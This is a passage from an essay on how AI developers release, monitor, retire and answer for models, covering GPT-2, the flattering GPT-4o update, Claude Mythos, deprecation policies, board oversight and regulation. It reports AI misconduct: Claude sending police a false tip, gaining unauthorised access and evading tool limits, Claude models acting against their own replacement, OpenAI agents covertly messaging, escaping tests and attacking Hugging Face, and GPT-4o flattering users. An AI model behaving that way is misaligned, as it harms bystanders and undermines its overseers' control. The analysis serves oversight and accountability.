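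Since its first policy, Anthropic has moved from relying on rules towards relying on arguments. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new risks or be too cautious. By February 2026, it said it was increasingly hard to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). This is a serious problem for rules, because nobody can set a useful numerical limit on an ability they don't know how to measure.

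Rules are still easier to enforce than safety cases in one respect, because an employee or journalist can point out a violation without being an expert on biological weapons, whereas a weak safety case may satisfy everyone allowed to read it. Developers should keep firm rules for what they can measure, such as whether the safeguard tests were finished before release, and use safety cases for the rest. Judgement is more useful for stopping a release than for waiving a requirement, because people who want to launch can usually find a reason to make an exception.

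### GPT-2: publishing in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. It withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. No safety framework existed, so OpenAI judged the risk from samples of the model's writing and guesses about misuse. At first it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (weights). It released the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version in November.

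OpenAI could not take back any of these versions, but it could stop before publishing the next. The delays also gave researchers time to collect evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI also reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The small difference in credibility was better evidence for the final release than the lack of known misuse, because it measured what the largest version would add. People who use a text generator for fraud rarely disclose it, so misuse could have gone unnoticed.

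Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. In August, two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, trained using about $50,000 worth of computing. Withholding GPT-2 had therefore delayed the public release of a model of its size by about six months. The delay was still useful for studying how to detect generated text, but OpenAI could not have kept the technology from others for long.

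### GPT-4o: good scores and uneasy testers

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, agreed with their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said the following week that the update had done well in its standard tests and that a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for flattery, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

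The user trial could not have settled the testers' doubts. It measured whether users preferred the update, and users may prefer an overly agreeable model because people often like being flattered. The Preparedness Framework would not have helped either, because it covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI had moved persuasion out of it ten days earlier.

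After users complained, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and the next day began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI could restore the old version because the model ran on its own computers, but doing so did not undo any bad decisions people had made in the meantime. OpenAI promised to treat problems like this as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is testers' impressions.

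One bad outcome doesn't show that every uneasy tester should be able to stop an update. Testers may often dislike changes that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI has not said how often that happens. But the testers' concern in this case was specific enough to investigate. With only a short delay, OpenAI could have written some conversations in which a good answer would have to disagree with the user, and compared the old and new versions on them.

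### Claude Mythos: one model with different access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to a small group of partners, including large technology companies and banks, because the model appeared able to find security flaws in widely used software. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one weeks later*, reports that the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with bank chiefs to warn them about the model. On 2 June Anthropic gave another 150 organisations access.

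The restriction seems to have come from judgement. Anthropic's current policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but none for hacking, and its list of changes since February does not include removing one. The company's most consequential release decision that spring therefore concerned a danger its policy had no threshold for. The decision shows good judgement, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the policy, or accused Anthropic of breaking the policy if the company had released the model to everyone.

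Limiting access to partners gave them time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It also let Anthropic choose which companies got that protection first, and it kept out evaluators who rely on public access. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, raised a similar objection to an executive order signed on 2 June, which set up voluntary government reviews of up to 30 days before release. He worried that the order gave the head of the National Security Agency too much discretion over which "trusted partners" would get early access. If the company or agency choosing partners published its criteria, excluded organisations could challenge its choices.

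Anthropic later opened Mythos-class models to the public as Fable, which has stronger safeguards, and kept Mythos itself for approved organisations. Both products use the same underlying model, so a capability score can't justify treating them differently. Anthropic's case for releasing Fable depends on the safeguards, and anyone who defeats them could get much of what Mythos offers. For Mythos, the case depends more on how well Anthropic vets customers and watches for misuse.

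OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch the model could help with defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from writing working attacks. OpenAI planned to offer the advanced functions first to a group of testers and then through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Both companies can expand or withdraw this access as they learn more, which they could not do if they published the weights.

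## What a developer owes after release

Stewardship means the duties a developer still has for a model after releasing it. A company can carry out some of these duties well and others badly. Anthropic and OpenAI run their models on their own computers, so they can change a model after launch without customers noticing.

| Duty | Who gains most | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a named version stable | Customers and researchers who built on it | Computers to run several versions at once |
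| Announce changes | The same people, who then know when to retest | Staff time, and a few hints to attackers |
| Test again after a change | Anyone who relies on the old results | Slower updates |
| Watch for harm | Users and bystanders | Computing, reviewers and some of users' privacy |
| Report incidents | The people affected, and other developers | Embarrassment and legal risk |
| Correct or withdraw a faulty version | People it would otherwise harm | Lost sales and disrupted customers |
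| Retire models in an orderly way | Customers and researchers | Capacity that a newer model could use |

### How "the same model" changes

A product like ChatGPT consists of a model and the software around it, and the developer can change any part while keeping the name. An earlier evaluation becomes outdated if the change could alter the conclusion people draw from it.

| What changes | Example | Results that may become stale |
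|---|---|---|
| Weights | More training on users' feedback | All of them |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | An instruction to give shorter answers | Behaviour, and scores on tasks that need long answers |
| Filters | Stricter blocking of hacking requests | Refusal rates and scores for the public product |
| Routing (the choice of which model answers a request) | Easy questions go to a cheaper model | Any score for the product as a whole |
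| Tools | Web browsing or a longer memory | Low scores on tasks where the tool helps |

Some retests are unnecessary. A stricter filter, for example, doesn't affect a capability score measured with the filters off. A new tool can undermine a finding that a model could not build a working attack, but not a finding that it could. Developers should therefore prioritize repeating the tests whose low scores they used to justify a release.

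### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In one test, they gave the model 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked it to think step by step about whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped writing out its steps. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, and it said nearly every number was not prime.

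Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, but *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) disputed this. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a model can keep a capability but stop showing it in response to a particular prompt. In the first version of the study, every number in the primality test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They added 500 composites and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that the two versions were equally bad at the task.

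The 84.0% comes from the revised study, which includes composites, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored only 50%. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version could apparently rule out those with small factors. Even so, the fall in accuracy shows only that the old prompt had stopped working, since another prompt might have made the June version write out its steps again.

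The study's programming test had a similar problem. It checked whether the model's whole answer would run as a program, so the model's June version lost marks for adding helpful text around its code. The version of the study that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised did not check whether the code itself was correct.

The distinction matters for safety claims, but much less to a business whose software has just stopped working. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that users come to trust a certain behaviour, which then changes without their knowledge (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). The programmer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker, but thought the lack of release notes might matter more.

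Customers can detect large changes with a short test. If Chen and colleagues had put only 50 of their questions to each version, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 17 points, small enough to detect a fall of 33 points. But customers who test this way find a change only after it has happened, and they still have to work out the cause.

### What dated versions solved

Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions because OpenAI offered them separately. Developers now commonly give each version its own name. For example, Anthropic's "claude-opus-4-5-20251101" includes a date, while the company's newer model names include only a version number. Either kind of name works if the developer never reuses it for different weights. Customers can then choose when to move to a new version, and researchers can state exactly which one they tested.

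A fixed version does not guarantee that an old test will still run. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page shows that the October 2026 version of its programming interface rejects any request that sets the temperature. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.1, so nobody could run their test with the same setting on Anthropic's newest models. People who use a chat app usually have even less control, because the developer chooses the system prompt, filters and routing.

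### Codex, GPT-4o and the end of access

Once a developer retires a closed model, outsiders can't ask it a new question, so they may never find out whether an odd result came from the model or from a mistake in the test.

OpenAI's original Codex, a 2021 model that wrote computer code, is the best-known case of researchers losing access to a model they relied on. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex. Narayanan and Kapoor protested in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (*OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*). They had found 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, which was probably an undercount. OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5, but results from a different model can't show whether the Codex results were right. One user, Kevin Fischer, called building on OpenAI's models "pretty risky" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI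 kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*).

OpenAI responded by offering researchers continued access to Codex for a limited period. AI Snake Oil objected that OpenAI had not specified who counted as a researcher, how long applicants would wait or when the access would end. OpenAI also kept dated versions of its newer models for only three months at the time, less time than most journals take to review a paper.

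Ordinary users can also depend on a particular model, as some did on GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many people complained that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, but kept versions available to software developers.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and gives each new model a tentative earliest retirement date about a year after launch. Its notice periods ranged from about two months to just over six for retirements announced in 2025, but have all been between 60 and 62 days for those announced in 2026 with a date. The dates apply only to platforms Anthropic operates, while Amazon's Bedrock service and part of Google's cloud set their own.

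Sixty days' notice before a model is retired is reasonable for a company that has to move its software to a new one, though it may be too short for a hospital or bank that must test every change. It is of little use to scientists who want to reproduce earlier results. Claude Opus 4.1 was retired exactly one year after the date in its name, so someone who reads a paper about it today cannot rerun the experiments, however carefully the researchers recorded them.

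### Keeping the weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives several reasons, including research, the attachment some users feel to particular models, and safety. In some tests, Claude models that faced replacement and had no other way to object took misaligned actions to avoid it.

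In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praised the promise to keep old models' weights and said he had seen nothing like it at other AI companies, but he wanted practical ways for people to use those models. Outsiders can't rerun evaluations on a model whose weights are only stored. Anthropic says it cannot keep every model available because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. So far it has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says paying users can still chat with the model and others can apply for API access. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

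Anthropic could load each retired model for a week once a year and run all the tests that researchers had submitted. This would cost less than permanent access, because most of the cost comes from keeping a model ready to answer at any moment, which researchers rarely need. Anthropic would also have to keep the old system prompts and safeguards, because the weights alone are not enough to reproduce a result about the product.

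### Models that anyone can keep

Researchers can keep running an open-weight model after its developer retires it, and if the developer has published a hash of the file, two teams can confirm that they have the same model. The European Open Source AI Index uses the Codex case to argue that reproducible research requires strictly open models.

That rule is too strict, because researchers also need to study the closed models that hundreds of millions of people use, and a result about an open model may not apply to a closed one. A good compromise is to include at least one open model in every study. If the closed models become unavailable, other teams can still check that the method gives the reported result on the open one.

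Once people have copies of a model, its developer cannot correct those copies. It can only publish a fixed version and warn the companies that host the old one. It can no longer carry out most of the later duties in the table, which is a good reason to test more thoroughly before release.

### A false tip to the police

A developer also has to watch what its models do in its own tests. In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated exercise in which Claude Haiku 4.5, released the previous autumn, invented tasks for randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, but the website contained no description.

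Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions will nearly always miss something. Anthropic could have used saved copies of webpages, so that no form the model submitted would have reached anyone.

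The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July and that Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and published its report on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Most of that delay came from poor monitoring, so a strict deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have changed little. The nine days are harder to excuse than the two that followed. Anthropic may have needed time to investigate the causes, but the police needed only the date and text of the tip to find it in their records. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the incident until Anthropic contacted them. The police then confirmed that the website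 had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of incident: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the names of the organisations at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is justified, but it means outsiders can check the claim about impact only where an affected organisation speaks publicly, as the Philadelphia police did.

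More serious incidents have gone unnoticed for longer. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It had used a quick search so that it could disclose them sooner, and that search missed a fourth case, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, so an outside evaluator's request helped uncover the incident about seven months after it happened.

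Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as serious. It published this result on 9 September, nineteen days before it discovered the false tip. The tip does not contradict the result, because Anthropic considers it much less severe than a break-in. But a search for signs of hacking may also easily miss a model that lies through an ordinary web form.

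The same problem affects one of the company's corrections. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that stops a test and alerts a person when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier would probably not have stopped the false tip, since Haiku was supposed to have internet access. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. This protects against much more, but it makes tests of web-browsing agents less realistic.

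### Which duties need outside pressure

Correcting a released model can conflict with keeping it available for study. OpenAI was right to quickly replace the GPT-4o update that flattered users, but anyone who wants to study why it did so needs that exact version. A developer can withdraw a faulty version from the public and keep it available to approved researchers, as long as it publishes the approval criteria and says how long access will last.

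Announcing changes is the easiest duty. A developer can write a dated entry in a public log in a few minutes, so that every customer knows when to retest, and can leave out details of its filters that would help attackers. Retesting takes the developer more work, and running the full set of pre-release tests after every small edit to a system prompt would be excessive. Running a short fixed test after each change, and the full set only for new weights or tools, would catch most large problems with reasonable effort.

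Developers already have a commercial reason to provide stable versions and fair notice, because customers who build on a model can switch to a competitor. The Philadelphia police were not Anthropic's customers in this case, so they had no such leverage. Bystanders like them gain the most from monitoring and prompt reporting, but the developer pays for both and suffers the embarrassment, so companies will probably do too little of either unless outsiders insist. Monitoring customers' conversations intrudes on their privacy, which is a good reason to limit it. But that concern hardly applies to a company's own automated tests, where Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip.

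## Who answers inside the company

Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Whether anyone in particular has to explain a delay like that depends on how a company divides authority among its staff, executives and board.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a manager, a board, a court or a parliament. A chief executive who writes a frank blog post about a mistake has given an account, but readers can't make him answer questions or cut his pay.

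Being accountable is different from causing harm, holding a title, being blamed or being legally liable. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the false tip, but nobody can hold a model to account, because it has no job or money to lose. A head of safety may have no power to stop a release and no duty to explain one. People online can blame an engineer without hearing her side. A company can be liable and pay damages without any of its executives having to justify their decisions.

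### Many hands

When many people contribute to a decision, each can truthfully say that their part was small or reasonable, and nobody takes responsibility for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reconstructed the sequence of events from OpenAI's disclosures. In May a team noticed that agents in separate test environments were leaving each other messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June incident staff linked suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack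 on Hugging Face. OpenAI realised a week later that its own models were responsible, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

Two employees had also warned top executives by email, months earlier, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by Business Standard. The executives answered that testing had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

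The team that saw the messages may have had no say in how OpenAI monitored its tests, and the incident staff did not set the release schedule. The executives may never have heard about the messages. Each could give a fair account of their own part, but together the accounts would still not explain why nobody stopped the evaluation.

Bovens describes four ways to deal with the problem of many hands. A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, make the person at the top answer for everyone, make every member answer for the whole, or make each person answer for their own part. Treating the company as a single actor is useful to courts, but it does not help a board decide whom to question. Making every member answer for the whole is unfair to junior staff. Making each person answer for their own part is the fairest, but it misses failures that occur between one person's job and the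 next, as several did here. Making the person at the top answer for everyone covers those failures, though it can seem harsh on leaders who did not know what was happening below them.

### Why the people who can stop a release should answer for it

The argument for holding those leaders to account goes like this:

1. They control the choice, because they could delay the model, restrict it or cancel it.
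2. They have the best evidence about its risks, or can demand it.
3. They gain from shipping, while much of any harm falls on other people.
4. Someone who controls a risky choice, can learn about the risks and gains from taking them should have to justify the choice to an independent forum that can impose consequences.
5. So the people with authority over a release should answer for it.

The first premise matters most, because it makes little sense to ask someone to justify a choice they did not have. The third is the reason the forum has to be independent. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. With that much money involved, a forum of shareholders would have much the same reasons to favour a launch as the executives it was questioning.

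One objection is that if executives face consequences only for dangers they knew about, they will learn not to ask about dangers. The second premise therefore has to cover both what they knew and what they could have found out with reasonable effort.

Suppose an evaluator missed a danger because she gave a model 10 million tokens per attempt on a simulated network attack that needed at least 30 million, then reported that the model could not complete the attack. She controlled the test but not the release, so she should answer to her manager for choosing that token limit. Whoever approved the release should explain why they relied on one small test. If she wrote that her result was only a lower bound and someone cut that sentence from the summary, the person who cut it has the most to explain.

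An executive who relied on a false report is a harder case, because the second premise seems to fail. Suppose his staff told him they had finished all the safeguard tests when they had not. If he asked for the records and someone forged them, he still owes an account of what he checked, but he deserves little blame. If he had announced that the launch date was fixed and asked nobody to check, he helped to produce the false report. Accountability is useful here because the forum can find out which of these happened before it decides on any consequences.

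If nobody tells a board about a release, as happened at OpenAI in 2022, the board can't justify it. But directors can decide what managers have to report to them, so they should answer for weak reporting rules, and the managers should answer for staying silent.

### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 with users of its Bing search engine in India, without the joint board's approval. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) recounts that OpenAI's independent directors learned about the missed approval only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour meeting of OpenAI's board. Neither Sam Altman, the chief executive, nor Greg Brockman, the president, had mentioned it in the meeting.

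The New York Times reported the test in 2024, based partly on an account from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

The test seems to have been small, and its users probably came to little harm. It is still a serious failure of accountability because Microsoft could release the model without the joint board's permission, and the people who knew about the missed approval did not have to tell OpenAI's directors. It would have helped if the companies had used technical controls to block public access until the joint board approved the model, and had required managers to tell both companies' directors about any missed approval within a day or two.

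### Who decides, on paper

The companies' published policies divide the work in different ways.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else can stop a release | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 framework and later agreements) | Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | OpenAI's leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The committee, for major releases |
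| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Staff who write the capability and safeguard reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its general powers | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before a release that needed these reports |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025 framework) | Staff who write the plan for handling a dangerous capability | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | Google's management, through its general powers | Government authorities, in some serious cases |
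| Microsoft (2025 framework) | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The board, through its general powers | The same executives |

Anthropic and Google have since revised their policies, and in August OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, so some details may have changed. But at all four companies, people who work there make the first decision. A council can also recreate the problem of many hands, because each member can say that the others agreed.

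In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements. Under the framework, one subsidiary is responsible for complying with California's law and another, in Ireland, with the EU's code of practice. Seven kinds of official or group can propose changes, including the general counsel, the head of preparedness and the Safety Advisory Group, and the legal department runs the process. The company must document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might later undermine that reasoning. This document would be very useful to a forum, and more useful if it named the person responsible. Any of the four companies could add a line to each system card saying who approved the release and when, which would take almost no effort.

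### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee, formed in 2024, could only make recommendations, and Sam Altman was a member. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reports that the company replaced it later that year. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* names four members of the new committee: Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who chairs it; Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and it can delay a launch until OpenAI addresses its concerns.

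In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and its nonprofit parent kept some control. The Safety and Security Committee now belongs to the nonprofit's board. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release, and the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security.

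The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He also said that its requests for more information had delayed other models and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is better evidence than any policy document, though the public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee.

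The Hugging Face attack was a harder test of the committee. As of September, it was not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes from test environments. Its power to halt releases is also of limited use when the danger arises in testing, months before a release. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the committee had any staff of its own, and the committee's members work part-time. They therefore depend on the people they oversee for most of their information. Two or three full-time investigators who reported only to the committee would help it more than another formal power.

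The overlap between OpenAI's two boards is another weakness. In September, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the corporation's board. The agreements required at least one more such director within a year of the restructuring. OpenAI had appointed two new directors by then, but each joined both boards and runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

### Anthropic's officer and trust

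Anthropic's 2025 policy put more responsibility on one person. The Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and release decisions that fell under the policy, interpreted its rules, received reports of violations and had to notify the board promptly of serious ones. The board therefore knew whom to question, which is an advantage over a council. In October 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He surely understood the models, but he also had a large stake in their success. An officer without equity, whom only the board could dismiss, would be more independent, though Anthropic might struggle to find one with the same knowledge.

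The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to supply some of that independence. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of the company's directors. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees to elect a majority in time. They can't veto a release, but they can influence the company by choosing directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. This influence is slow but may affect many releases. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this provision a failsafe in case the arrangement worked badly, but it also weakens the trust when it matters most, in a serious conflict between safety and shareholders' money.

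### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Microsoft was not among the signers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

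1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

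The fourth layer is the most valuable for accountability. If auditors report directly to directors, managers can't keep a problem from the board by leaving it off the agenda, as happened with the test in India.

But the accord is voluntary, and its text fits on one page. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could choose a friendly auditor or put a major customer on the committee, and still call either one independent. As the press described them, none of the four layers gives the committee power to stop a release, sets a deadline for repairs or requires anyone to publish the findings.

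No body above the company holds it to account either. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools but did not name any members. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both described the accord as a start. That is fair, since OpenAI already had internal controls, outside evaluators and a board committee when its models attacked Hugging Face.

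### Internal audit

The accord's second layer resembles internal audit, which is standard at listed companies and banks. Internal auditors are employees or contractors of the company, but they report directly to the board on whether its controls work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides what they could examine at an AI developer into three levels. The first is the model, including whether its dangerous-capability tests are sound. The second is the systems around the model, such as monitoring and access controls. The third is governance, including who can approve a release and who can override a safeguard.

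Model audits reveal the most about dangerous capabilities, but they need scarce experts, slow down releases and go out of date quickly. Governance audits are cheaper, cause less friction and stay useful for longer. Outside evaluators already do some model audits, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking governance across whole companies. A developer that can afford only one kind should therefore probably start with governance. An auditor could catch a case like the test in India just by comparing everything the company has released with everything the safety board has approved.

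Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss three releases in a row. More frequent audits take up the time of the safety staff who test the models. Giving auditors deep access to technical secrets creates a security risk, but without that access they have to trust what others tell them. Even if an audit establishes that a company followed its own rules, those rules may be too weak.

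Microsoft's 2025 framework places its AI governance under independent internal audit and board oversight. This is promising, but the audit reports are not public, so outsiders can't tell how often the auditors examine AI releases or what they find.

### Staff who speak up and staff who leave

Employees often learn about a problem before any auditor does. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring were right, but they sent their warning to executives who wanted the tests finished quickly. A reporting channel works much better if reports go to someone who is not responsible for the schedule.

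*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same New York Times report, includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took every safety report seriously and had dedicated internal channels for concerns. He also said it had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster. His reply does not explain why executives rejected these two warnings. Employees told the newspaper that Brockman and the head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, so a board that wanted an explanation could question them first.

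Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff could report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promised to protect them from retaliation. Complaints about the officer's own conduct could go to a director. Microsoft's framework also offers anonymity and protection. These promises are worth having, but colleagues in a small team can often guess who wrote an anonymous report, and a manager can hold back a promotion without giving a reason.

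Contracts can also silence people. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's equity in this way, and released former employees from the agreements.

Some employees have resigned and publicly criticized their companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, personally put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called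 the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Resigning is a sacrifice, which makes these warnings more credible, but they are still a weak check. Outsiders can do little to test a claim that a culture is broken, whereas the two employees' emails dealt with a specific failure that a board could have investigated within days. A person who leaves also loses access to the evidence and can no longer object internally to the next release. On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. If many scarce experts left together, they might force a company to slow down, but if only a few leave, the company keeps its schedule and loses some of the people most likely to question it.

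To learn more from these departures, a board committee like OpenAI's could interview everyone who leaves a safety team, without managers present, and ask which warnings they raised and who responded.

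## Who answers to the public

The people a release could harm have no say over who sits on a company's board or what its auditors examine. A developer answers to them only if someone outside the company has the legal power to ask questions and impose consequences. Lawmakers can require developers to publish their evidence, test their models to a set standard, or get permission before release. They can also let injured people sue afterwards.

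| Approach | Who must show what | To whom | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | The developer: its safety framework and test results | The public | Before or at release | Fines of up to $1 million per violation in California |
| Duty to be tested | The developer: proper evaluations of the model | A regulator | Before release, and again as risks change | In the EU, fines of up to 3% of worldwide sales, or withdrawal of the model |
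| Permission | The developer: that the model is safe enough | A regulator | Before release | No release |
| Liability | The injured person: that carelessness or a defective product caused the harm | A court | After harm | Damages |

These approaches differ most when nobody is sure whether a model is dangerous. Doubt keeps the model off the market if the developer needs permission, but it protects the developer if injured people have to sue, because those people have to prove their case.

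### Publishing in California and New York

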